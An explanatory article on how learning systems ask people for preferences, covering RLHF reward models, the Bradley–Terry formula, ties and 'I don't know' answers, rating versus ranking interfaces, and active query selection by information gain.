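# Asking people for their preferences while an AI system is learning

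## What is a preference query, and how does a machine learn from the answer?

In a preference query, a learning system asks a person which of several outcomes they prefer, or how good a single outcome is. Developers use these queries for what *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) calls hard-to-specify problems. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, a comfortable robot movement or a pleasant hearing-aid setting, but most people can say which of two they prefer. Developers collect these judgements, fit a model to them, and use the model in place of the missing formula.

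Many people have answered a preference query in ChatGPT, which sometimes shows a user two replies to a request with the line "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better" (quoted in the forum thread *Stupid Feature*). When the user picks one, the company can store the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected one. Lambert notes that some applications train future models on such choices, while others only use them to compare models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation around a piece of feedback such as a thumbs-up, even when the user has otherwise opted out of training.

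If the click is used for training, developers can follow the method that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods were reused for ChatGPT. They first train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a number predicting how much people would like that reply. They adjust it until chosen replies tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. They then train the policy, which is the rule or model that produces the system's behaviour. In a chatbot, the policy is the language model itself. It generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of reply more probable. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

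A single choice has very little effect on the final model. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the last stage of training on 31,000 prompts that came with no human judgements. One person's choice therefore affects other people's conversations only through the reward model's predictions about replies that the person never saw. This indirect method does work, at least in the judgement of the project's contractors, who preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

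### From a choice to a number

The reward model has to produce numbers, and the person has given only a choice. To get from one to the other, the modeller assumes that every outcome has a latent utility, an unobserved number that explains the person's answers. The further apart two utilities lie, the more reliably the person picks the higher one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this exact:

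$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the latent utilities, and the left side of the equation is the probability that the person chooses A over B. If the left-hand reply has a utility of 1 and the right-hand reply has 0, then $e^1$ is about 2.72, $e^0$ is 1, and the predicted probability of choosing the left-hand reply is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. Equal utilities give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

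The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. Utilities of 101 and 100 also give 73%, so a raw reward score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts comparisons outside its training data and by the behaviour it produces when used. Because the scores have no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues had to set one by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstration replies averaged zero.

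Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer knows the choices and searches for utilities that would have made them probable. Suppose the current estimates are 1 for the left-hand reply and 0 for the other, which gives the left-hand reply a 73% chance of being picked. If the user picks it, the update raises its utility in proportion to 1 − 0.73, or 0.27. If the user picks the other one, the update lowers it in proportion to 0.73, nearly three times as much. The developer can then use the same probability to update the policy. In the Google DeepMind study *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) subtract one half from a reply's predicted chance of beating its rival. A reply with a 73% chance gets +0.23 and becomes more probable, its rival gets −0.23 and becomes less probable, and a penalty term keeps the policy from changing too much at once.

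People also misclick and answer without reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is a coin flip. In the example, this changes the prediction from 73% to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 71%. The correction matters more for lopsided pairs, because the predicted share can never pass 95%, however large the gap in utility, and one slip on an obvious question no longer forces a drastic revision of the utilities.

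The formula discards some information. The user in the forum thread complained that ChatGPT often showed them two wrong replies and made them choose one. Lambert points out that a reward model can still learn from such a pair, since the chosen reply only has to be better than the other. But the stored answer doesn't record that the user thought both were bad. The formula also treats every split in the answers as chance. If 73% of answers favour the left-hand reply, that could mean either that each person wavers or that 73% of people firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and warns against treating their judgements as ground truth.

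### Asking and inferring

People also reveal preferences without answering a question. They click on one result and skip another, show a robot how to do a job, push its arm aside, or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one scheme covers most of these acts. It treats each act as a choice from a set of options, translates every option into something the robot could do, and applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the whole set instead of to a pair. For example, a person who switches the robot off has chosen "off" over letting it continue, which implies that the robot's planned movement was worse than standing still. Robotics researchers still use this scheme, as in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

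A system that infers preferences from a click or a demonstration must guess which alternatives the person had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse estimates of what the person wants. When the system asks a direct question, it knows the options because it presented them.

*Preference Elicitation for Interface Optimization* (Gajos and Weld, 2005) describes Arnauld, a tool that learned how people like their software laid out. A user's change to a layout can have more than one explanation. Suppose she replaces the sliders for the room lights with drop-down boxes. She may dislike sliders, or she may like them but want to remove the tabs that the program added because the sliders took up so much room. Arnauld used the first interpretation, and when a change affected other parts of the window, it also asked her whether the new layout was better overall.

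Inferred preferences require no extra effort from the person, which is why Gajos and Weld used both kinds. Demonstrations, however, take skill. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) add in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone who drives aggressively may well want a self-driving car that doesn't.

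### Asking once and asking in a loop

Preference elicitation is older than chatbots. Economists, medical researchers and designers of decision-support software developed it to help people choose among complicated options, and designers of recommender systems took up the related problem of predicting which films or books a person would like. Gajos and Weld applied elicitation to software interfaces in 2005. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups (Akrour and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues) independently combined preferences with reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks in 2017, and AI labs began applying it to language models in 2019. Lambert now describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as one component of post-training, the tuning that follows a language model's initial training on text. Another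 component rewards answers that a program can check.

Much of this earlier work already had the form of a learning loop, a repeated cycle of acting, asking and updating:

1. The policy acts, and its behaviour supplies outcomes to judge.
2. The system selects two or more of them, at random or by active query selection (choosing the question whose answer it expects to be most useful).
3. A person answers.
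4. The answer changes the reward model.
5. The new reward model changes the policy, and the cycle returns to step 1 with different behaviour to judge.

One-time calibration has the same steps without the return. The starting policy supplies the outcomes, people answer every question, the developers fit the reward model and tune the policy, and the questions stop. In words, the possible schedules look like this:

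- **One-time (offline):** starting policy → all questions → reward model → tuned policy → stop.
- **Periodic:** policy → large round of questions → new reward model → new policy → next large round.
- **Online:** policy → small batch of questions → small update to both models → next small batch.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states the difference compactly: offline, the fitted model has no influence on the data, whereas online, the policy that produces the next outcomes already depends on all the earlier answers. Asghari and colleagues put numbers on the schedules. They had 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64. Their offline version collected every choice on replies from the starting policy. The periodic version trained a new policy after every 400 batches, which comes to 25,600 choices a round and about eight rounds in all. The online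 version could update after each batch, more than 3,000 times. (A large reward model simulated the human choices, so the study says nothing about how real people cope with any of these schedules.)

Real projects don't always fit these categories neatly, and the labels are used inconsistently. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated Anthropic's models about once a week and called the method "online", though Asghari and colleagues would call it periodic. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses "online" for any adaptive collection of further answers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their cycle could repeat indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from policies that had learned only from demonstrations, so InstructGPT is closer to one-time calibration. According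 to Lambert, companies that sell preference data also work in rounds, delivering weekly batches over six weeks in a typical contract.

The schedule of questions affects which outcomes people get to compare. If tuning produces a kind of reply that the starting policy almost never wrote, answers collected only once, before tuning, contain no judgements of it, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If people are asked repeatedly during tuning, that kind of reply can appear in the next batch of questions.

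Whether questions are asked once at the start or throughout learning also affects what the person knows when answering. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (2018) describes a tourist choosing cities, transport and activities for a trip to Italy, and observes that people are unaware of most of their own criteria until they browse the options. After ten questions about cities, she might realise that she most minds time spent on trains. One-time calibration records only what she knew at the start. Repeated questioning can pick up the new criterion if the model can represent it, but her later answers may also depend on which options she happened to see. *Lecture 8*, from the website of Lambert's textbook, lists changes in preferences over time and context as a problem for collecting a label once and training on it repeatedly.

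If a person gives a wrong answer during one-time calibration, the mistake stays in the data unless somebody later cleans it. In a loop, later answers can outweigh the mistake, and the person may notice the system behaving oddly and say so, but recovery isn't guaranteed. Christiano and colleagues fitted their reward model to all the comparisons so far, which dilutes an early mistake without removing it. Meanwhile, the mistake has already influenced the policy and, through it, the outcomes that people judge next.

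### Reliability, burden and bias

Reliability is the extent to which a second round of questioning would give the same result. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, defines it as one minus a ratio, the average error variance of the estimates divided by the variance of the real differences between people. If the error variance is 0.2 and the variance of the real differences is 1, reliability is 0.8. More answers raise reliability, but each one adds to the person's burden, meaning the time, effort and interruption involved in answering.

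Bias is error that leans in one direction. Annotators may reward a confident tone even when the response is wrong, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and Lambert adds that length, flattery and formatting also sway them. Collecting more of their answers does not correct this bias.

Suppose careful readers would choose a short, accurate reply over a long, vague one 60% of the time. Chance typically moves the result by about 5 percentage points with 100 independent answers, but only half a point with 10,000, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Now suppose a quarter of the answers that would have gone to the short reply go to the long one instead because it looks thorough. The short reply's share drops to 45%. In the Bradley–Terry model, its score relative to the long reply falls from +0.41 to −0.20, so the reward model now scores the vaguer reply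 higher. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this, because it only reduces the random variation around 45%.

Random answers do less harm than a bias toward longer replies. If one answer in ten is random, the share favoring the better reply, without any length bias, falls from 60% to 59%. More data won't recover that percentage point, but the better reply still wins, and a developer who knows roughly how often people answer carelessly can correct for it, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming a 10% rate. A bias toward length needs a separate check, such as having people compare replies of equal length.

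## Should people rate, choose or rank?

A developer who wants to learn how someone likes their photos edited can ask for a score, a choice or an order. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, classify such answer formats by how many options the person sees at once and by whether the person gives each option a value, puts the options in order, or does both. (They leave out open-ended answers in words.) For three edits of one photo, A, B and C, the main formats look like this:

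| Format | A possible answer | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating | B: 70 out of 100 | B's position on this person's scale |
| Choice between two | B over A | The order of one pair |
| Several ratings | A 65, B 70, C 20 | Three positions, and the order they imply |
| Strict ranking | B, then A, then C | The order of three pairs |
| Ranking with ties | A and B together, then C | The order, and one pair the person rates as equal |
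| Ranking with distances | A and B near "excellent", C at "terrible" | The order, any ties, and the rough size of the gaps |

A strict ranking of *n* options orders *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking five photos gives ten pairs in one answer. These pairs aren't independent judgements, because misplacing one photo can reverse up to four of them at once.

### How each format goes wrong

Ratings can show whether a person thinks an option is any good, which a preference for B over A cannot. But people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores that each annotator gave at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The annotators agreed more when they compared pairs. The correlation between an annotator's ranking and the group's ranged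 from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Annotators still differed in how often they called a tie between pairs, with some never doing so and others doing so in up to a quarter of cases.

Averaging over many raters removes part of the problem. When eight people scored how well captions fitted images in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), their average scores tracked the original dataset reasonably well, although the individuals agreed with each other noticeably less. A system that adapts to one person can't average over raters. It has only one scale to learn, but that person's scale may shift over time. Someone who gives an early photo 70 may give a better one 60 after seeing several excellent edits.

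*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses the case where each person has a hidden threshold for calling something good. The learner has to ask questions to find that threshold before the person's ratings help to rank anything, so comparisons need far fewer answers when the goal is a fine ranking. In *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), however, ratings, comparisons and mixtures of the two recovered the true scores about equally well, with a slight edge for comparisons. The case against ratings is thus strongest when every new rater has an unknown threshold.

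Choosing between two options requires no rating scale, but the choices can form a cycle. Suppose someone comparing photos picks A over B for its colour, B over C for its brightness, and C over A for its contrast. No set of latent utilities can reproduce these choices, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A. Given one answer for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model assigns all three photos the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, as it would for someone who was guessing, even though this person had a clear preference each time.

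A single ranking can't contain a circle, since a list has a top and a bottom. The person's criteria may still conflict, though, and a circle can still appear across two lists. The top option in one list may also be worse than the bottom option in another, which order alone can't show. To make lists comparable, the designer can repeat a familiar option in each one or let people place options on a labelled scale. Several ratings side by side provide such a scale, but Ou and colleagues suspect that people don't always notice how their slider positions compare.

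Many researchers prefer comparisons because they expect people to find them easier, though *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes this as an assumption. People also care about more than effort. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (2012), Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues had people enter holiday preferences in several ways. Participants liked methods that took little effort, but when a method let them express more, effort no longer predicted how much they liked it. Pommeranz and colleagues also cite a study of decision-support software in which people were less willing to accept the system when it forced them to trade off criteria, such as salary against holidays. Choosing between two finished outcomes is a different task, so that result is only weak evidence against asking for comparisons.

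### "Equally good" and "I don't know"

A person who answers "equally good" has judged both options and found little difference between them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot asking whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A person who answers "I don't know" hasn't reached a judgement. Someone who has to choose between two summaries of an article they haven't read may not be able to tell which is better, even though one could be far better than the other.

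Many datasets record neither answer. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines at the time typically excluded ties. Forcing a winner distorts the learned utilities, as *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues, and a small change to the Bradley–Terry model shows how. Bıyık and colleagues add a minimum perceivable difference, δ, which an option's advantage has to overcome:

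$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\delta - (u_A - u_B)}}$$

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability of choosing B, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". If δ is 0, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the original model. If δ is 1.1, two equally good options tie half the time.

When δ is 1.1 and A's utility is 1 higher than B's, people choose A about 47.5% of the time, choose B 11% of the time, and call a tie the other 41.5%. If the interface forbids ties and people flip a coin instead, A's share rises to 68%, and a learner using the ordinary Bradley–Terry model infers a gap of 0.77 instead of 1. A true gap of 3 shrinks proportionally less, to 2.54. Forced answers therefore change the inferred relative strength of preferences, and the learner can't correct this by rescaling every gap by the same factor.

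If people can declare a tie, the learner has to interpret it. It can treat the tie as evidence that the two options have similar utilities and move its estimates of them closer together, or it can ignore the tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two anonymous language models. About 30–40% of the comparisons were ties. Four standard rating systems predicted later results slightly better, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, when they ignored ties instead of moving the two models' ratings together. The closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how likely a tie was. Ties were 37% more likely on very easy prompts and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, where two models of very different ability can both be right, for example when asked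 for the capital of France.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) seems to report the opposite. Pairs of Chatbot Arena models had more ties when the margin between them was narrower (the correlation between margin and tie rate was −0.575). The results probably differ because Tang and colleagues looked at single comparisons, where the prompt matters a great deal, while *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* looked at model pairs with at least 200 decisive judgements each, so the effects of individual prompts largely averaged out.

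A learner can therefore treat a tie between two edits of the same photo as reasonable evidence that they have similar utility for that person, while a tie between two chatbots on one easy prompt is only weak evidence that the chatbots are equally good. But discarding ties leaves only the cases in which people saw a difference, which makes the options look easier to tell apart than they are.

An answer of "I don't know" should normally leave the estimated utilities unchanged. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a robot that asked people to choose between two movements and then to name the feature that mattered most. If someone couldn't name a feature, the robot still learned from the choice and skipped the second update. It also predicted that people would be stuck when all the features mattered about equally, and avoided asking then. That rule doesn't help when people lack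 information. They will keep answering "I don't know" however unequal the options are, and they need a better explanation of the options or a different question.

### Six interfaces in one experiment

Ou and colleagues built all six formats in the table above and compared them online. They wrote the paper in 2022 but posted it in 2026, so their summarisation program is a small language model from around 2022. They collected data from 635 people and screened for implausibly fast answers, inconsistent personal details and other problems. They kept 360 people, 30 for each combination of format and task.

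In one task, participants tuned four settings of a program that summarised news articles, including the length of the summary. In the other, they tuned five colour settings of a photo. Each person used one interface on three articles or three photos. For the first four rounds, the system showed options spread evenly across the possible settings. From the fifth round on, an optimiser used the answers to pick new settings, and participants could stop as soon as they were satisfied. The task ended after at most 20 rounds. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

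**Time.** Participants took longer over a round with several options than over a round with two. In the text task, however, they spent about as long on each summary in a pair as in a ranking with ties, and the data favoured "no difference" by roughly 14 to 1. Single ratings took longer per option than choosing between pairs. Rating one summary took about as long as choosing between two, and rating one photo took longer than choosing between two. One reason may be that the optimiser for pairs kept the current best option on screen, so only the other one was new.

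In both tasks, people who gave single ratings went through more rounds than people who chose between pairs or rated several options. Ou and colleagues report no significant difference between pairs and lists in the number of rounds or the time per option. For photos, however, their own statistics include a significant difference between pairs and rankings with ties on both measures.

Participants recorded more ties with lists than with pairs, but Ou and colleagues counted ties per pair of options, and a list contains more pairs. A fairer comparison is between the two ranking methods that allowed ties. People who ranked with distances recorded about twice as many ties in the text task as people who ranked without them, and about four times as many in the photo task. The labelled scale may explain this, since two photos that deserve the same label end up in the same place.

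In the text task, people who had to give a strict ranking ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as people whose ranking allowed ties. Many of them seem to have wanted to say "equal" and picked the closest option, so a designer who leaves out ties can't take every "I don't know" literally. For photos, people used "I don't know" less when ranking with distances than when comparing pairs or giving rankings with or without ties.

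In the text task, satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100 was about 69 for pairs, 65 for rankings with distances, 59 for rankings with ties, 58 for strict rankings and 56 for several ratings. Rankings with distances scored significantly higher than several ratings, but not significantly higher than the other three formats. For photos, all five formats scored between 58 and 64. Distances had their clearest advantage when people rated the clarity of their own feedback on photos, giving it 83 with distances and 69 with pairs. In the text task, the two formats scored about the same on clarity.

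### Does the study support rankings with distances?

Ou and colleagues recommend rankings with distances as the best of the list formats, arguing that it produced higher utility than all the others in both tasks. Their statistics support this only for photos. The table gives each format's utility relative to rankings with distances, so a negative number means the format had lower utility than the recommended one. The optimiser inferred the utility for formats that collect only choices or orders, while for ratings the utility is the score that people gave directly.

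| Format | Text task | Photo task |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two (inferred) | +0.229 (p < .001) | −0.170 (p < .001) |
| Strict ranking (inferred) | −0.007 (p = .780) | −0.061 (p = .032) |
| Ranking with ties (inferred) | −0.024 (p = .390) | −0.062 (p = .028) |
| Single rating (direct) | −0.078 (p = .012) | −0.123 (p < .001) |
| Several ratings (direct) | −0.042 (p = .169) | −0.183 (p < .001) |

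In the text task, pairs did much better than the recommended format of rankings with distances, which was statistically indistinguishable from three other formats. Yet Ou and colleagues write that rankings with distances significantly beat pairs and both other ranking formats in that task. Even if the signs are mistaken, the claim can't hold for both tasks, because their results for pairs go in opposite directions.

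The satisfaction results have a similar problem. The prose gives mean satisfaction in the text task as about 64 for pairs and 74 for rankings with ties, and concludes that people were more satisfied with lists. The statistical model's estimates are about 69 and 59, which reverse the order.

The inferred utilities may also not be comparable across formats, because their zero point and scale, like those of reward scores, are partly conventions of the model. A list gives the optimiser more pairs per round than a single choice, and the extra evidence can push the estimates further apart even if the photos are no better. The direct scores are not quite comparable either, because people moved a slider in the rating formats but placed options under labels in the ranking with distances.

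The optimisers also differed. Both rating formats used one method, pairs used another, and the three rankings used an extended version of the method for pairs. Ou and colleagues say they checked that the optimisers performed equally well, but the check they describe shows only that each beat random search on four artificial problems. The method for rankings apparently used only the order, and it discarded ties. If so, the distances never reached the optimiser, and any benefit of the labelled scale must have come from how it changed people's answers. An optimiser that used the distances might do better.

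The experiment indicates that comparing pairs is quick, that single ratings are a poor choice when the system asks people repeatedly, and that a strict ranking without a tie option leads people to answer "I don't know". Rankings with distances look promising for photos, which people can compare at a glance. For text, each extra option is another passage to read, and the experiment gives no good reason to prefer these rankings to pairs.

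### Judging whole groups at once

In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) let people compare groups of behaviours. Their interface sorts short videos of a simulated robot into groups and shows them in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, moves any clip that doesn't belong, and says which group is better. If one group has eight clips and the other has five, the system turns the answer into eight pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. An earlier system used every possible pair, which would be 40 here, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried that, training often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

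After half an hour of training, ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this interface and ordinary pairs. They gave feedback with each tool in seven three-minute rounds, and the models were retrained between rounds. The robot was a hopping figure, and participants had instructions to favour movement to the right first and height second. The researchers could therefore count mistakes, which isn't possible when people judge by their own taste.

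With groups, participants produced 86.7% more preferences in the same time, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% with pairs. The robots trained on groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained on pairs, and did better in seven of the ten sessions. Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in reward is statistically significant, given the small sample. The 86.7% counts pairs after the system has expanded each answer, so it doesn't mean that participants made 86.7% more decisions.

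A simulation in the same paper helps separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effect of their quality. When an algorithm chose the groups and every method was limited to the same number of pairs, group comparisons did worse than ordinary ones. When a simulated user who could see the true rewards chose the groups by exploring, they did somewhat better than ordinary pairs, though not significantly. Much of the gain from groups therefore comes from producing more pairs, and the rest depends on users choosing informative groups.

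The participants found the group interface more efficient and useful, but harder to use. The participant who trained the study's best robot used the group interface, but still called ordinary pairs "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the group interface for trained, attentive users and for fewer than about 200 behaviours per round.

### Rating first and comparing later

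A designer can also change the format partway through. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) considers how to pick the best few items from a large pool, such as the best two of 40 product ideas. Forty ideas form 780 pairs, and in most of those pairs neither idea is likely to be among the best. A quick thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each idea rules out the weak ones with much less effort than comparing pairs.

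In Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, a rating is right 75% of the time on average and a comparison 85%. Ratings help little once only good ideas remain, because most of those ideas get a thumbs-up. Under their model, an idea one standard deviation above the mean gets a thumbs-up 84% of the time, and an idea two standard deviations above gets one 98% of the time. If evaluators rate each idea once, both get a thumbs-up in 82% of cases, and the ratings don't show which is better. A single comparison puts them in the right order 92% of the time.

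Their method starts from this idea and chooses each question based on the results so far. With a budget equivalent to four ratings per item, it used most of the first half on ratings, then gradually shifted to comparisons among items near the cutoff. Goldberger and Rudi measured the utility lost by selecting the wrong items. This loss was between 1.3 and 16 times as large with ratings alone as with the combined method.

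Comparisons alone did much better. They performed about as well as the combined method when a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating. When a comparison used three times as much, the combined method did better, with its loss growing by 43–88% compared with 57–167% for comparisons alone. A fixed schedule, with ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second, was usually worse than the adaptive method, but by no more than 29%.

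These results all come from simulated evaluators, and the researchers chose how much effort each type of question takes and how accurate the answers are. The effort assumptions matter most, and they don't fit Ou and colleagues' timings well, since participants in that study took about as long to rate one summary as to choose between two. If a comparison takes no more effort than a rating, there is little reason to start with ratings. The accuracy assumptions matter too. When the simulated evaluators were considerably more accurate than the method assumed, its loss on the larger pools was 41% and 74% higher than with the correct settings, because its estimates for a few items became too certain too early and it collected too few answers about the rest.

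### Which format for which task?

For most systems that learn from untrained users, asking people to choose between two options is a sensible default, especially when each option takes time to read. The interface should offer both "about equal" and "I don't know", and the system should store these answers separately. A choice between two options doesn't show whether either is acceptable, so if the system needs a signal to stop, it should also ask for an occasional rating or provide an "I'm satisfied" button, as Ou and colleagues did.

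Rankings with distances are worth trying when people can take in several options at a glance, as with photos, colours or layouts, and there are few rounds. Strict rankings are hard to recommend when some options may be equally good. Group comparisons suit specialists who will use the tool long enough to make the training worthwhile.

Asking for ratings first and then comparisons works well when somebody has to pick a few winners from a large, fixed pool. Before adopting this method, a developer should time a few real users on both kinds of question, because it is worthwhile only if rating is much faster than comparing.

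## How does a system decide what to ask next?

If a system has fifty edits of a photo, most of the comparisons it could ask a person to make would teach it little, because it can already predict the answer or because the two edits look alike. Active query selection is an attempt to find the few comparisons that would teach it more.

Suppose a robot brings someone coffee and doesn't know whether this person cares more about speed or about the robot keeping its distance. Active selection then works as a cycle:

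1. The robot starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each hypothesis about the person's preferences. Here it gives speed and distance 50% each.
2. It goes through a list of candidate questions, each of which offers two routes, A and B. For each question, it predicts how likely the person is to choose A under each hypothesis, using a formula such as the Bradley–Terry model.
3. It scores each question by how useful it expects the answer to be.
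4. It asks the question with the highest score.
5. It updates its belief and returns to step 2.

The robot updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the person's answer if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If route A is fast but passes close by, someone who cares about speed might choose it 90% of the time, and someone who cares about distance 10% of the time. If the two hypotheses start at 50% each, an answer of "A" raises the probability of the speed hypothesis to 90%.

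Real systems consider far more than two hypotheses. In the experiments of Bıyık and colleagues, each hypothesis was a set of weights for features such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles. The robot represented its belief as a random sample of these sets, and it chose each question from 500,000 pairs of movements that the researchers had generated in advance. In *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a simulated car that learned this way drove erratically at first, kept to its lane after 30 comparisons and avoided collisions after 70.

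### Three ways to score a question

Here are three questions that the coffee robot could ask, with their scores under three common rules:

| Question | Chance of "A" if speed matters more | Chance of "A" if distance matters more | Ensemble disagreement (variance) | Information gain | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trade-off: much faster, or much farther away | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits | 2.2 |
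| Slight trade-off: a little faster, or a little farther away | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.03 bits | 0 |
| Two nearly identical routes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

**Ensemble disagreement** is the simplest of the three. The developer trains several reward models on different random samples of the same answers, then has each model predict the answer to every candidate question. Each question's score is the variance of the predictions. (In the table, each hypothesis represents one model.) Christiano and colleagues used this rule in 2017 as a rough approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than asking at random. Google DeepMind's information-directed exploration, a recent method for language models, also relies on estimates of the reward model's uncertainty.

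Variance measures only how far apart the predictions are. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.79 have the same variance as predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, but the answer carries three times as much information in the first case, 0.09 bits instead of 0.03. The difference comes from the rare answer "B", which would be strong evidence against the model that gave it a 1% chance.

**Information gain** is the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit, and a certainty has none. The coffee robot starts at 50:50, which is also 1 bit. Either answer to the clear trade-off moves its belief to 90:10, which has 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. Either answer to the slight trade-off moves it only to 60:40, which has 0.97 bits, so the gain is 0.03 bits. An answer about two nearly identical routes leaves the belief unchanged.

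Bıyık and colleagues write the same quantity in a second way, where *H* stands for entropy:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid \text{preferences})\right]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the robot already knew the person's preferences. In the coffee example, the robot expects the answer "A" half the time for all three questions, so the first term is always 1 bit. The second term is 0.47 bits for the clear trade-off, 0.97 for the slight one and 1 for the identical routes. Asking about the identical routes is pointless, even though no answer is harder to predict, because knowing the person's preferences wouldn't help to predict it.

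Bıyık, Losey and colleagues note in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021) that one comparison can never yield more than 1 bit of information. A robot needs about 10 bits to single out one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses. This takes at least ten perfectly reliable answers, or about 19 if each yields as much as the clear trade-off.

The **expected value of information** is how much the answer to a question would improve the system's decision on average. A question has value only if an answer could change the decision, so the robot has to know how good each decision would be. Suppose the fast route has a utility of 10 for someone who cares about speed and 0 for someone who cares about distance, while the wide route has utilities of 4 and 10. Without asking, the robot takes the wide route, which has an expected utility of 7 compared with 5 for the fast one.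 If it asks about the clear trade-off, it takes the fast route after "A" (expected utility 9) and the wide route after "B" (9.4). The average is 9.2, so the question is worth 9.2 − 7 = 2.2.

Asking about the slight trade-off is worth nothing, because the robot would do the same thing whatever the person said. Even after an answer of "A", the wide route is still better, with 6.4 compared with 6. If a chair blocks the fast route, asking about the clear trade-off is worth nothing either, although it still yields 0.53 bits of information.

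This makes expected value of information the natural rule for a robot that has one known decision to make. The rule is harder to use when the developer doesn't know what the system will later have to decide, or has no meaningful scale for the utilities. A robot that follows it can also stop asking too early if it looks only one question ahead. For example, two questions about slight trade-offs would together be worth 0.28, because two answers of "A" would switch the robot to the fast route, but the robot gives each question a score of zero and asks neither.

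Systems nevertheless normally look only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues claimed that choosing each question in turn by information gain is provably close to the best sequence. The 2021 paper drops this claim and says that information gain lacks such a guarantee. The guarantee would require questions to lose value as answers come in, but a surprising answer can raise their value again. Once the coffee robot has heard one "A", a second question about a clear trade-off is worth only 0.21 bits. If the person then says "B", the belief returns to 50:50 and the next such question is worth 0.53 bits again.

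### Questions that are informative and easy

Before Bıyık and colleagues proposed information gain for choosing questions, a popular rule in robotics was volume removal, which picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses. In effect, it favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict, so it gives the three coffee questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options always gets the maximum score. They argue that the rule worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to stop at other, more useful ones. When the search came closer to the maximum, it produced a question like the household robot's choice between two almost identical speeds.

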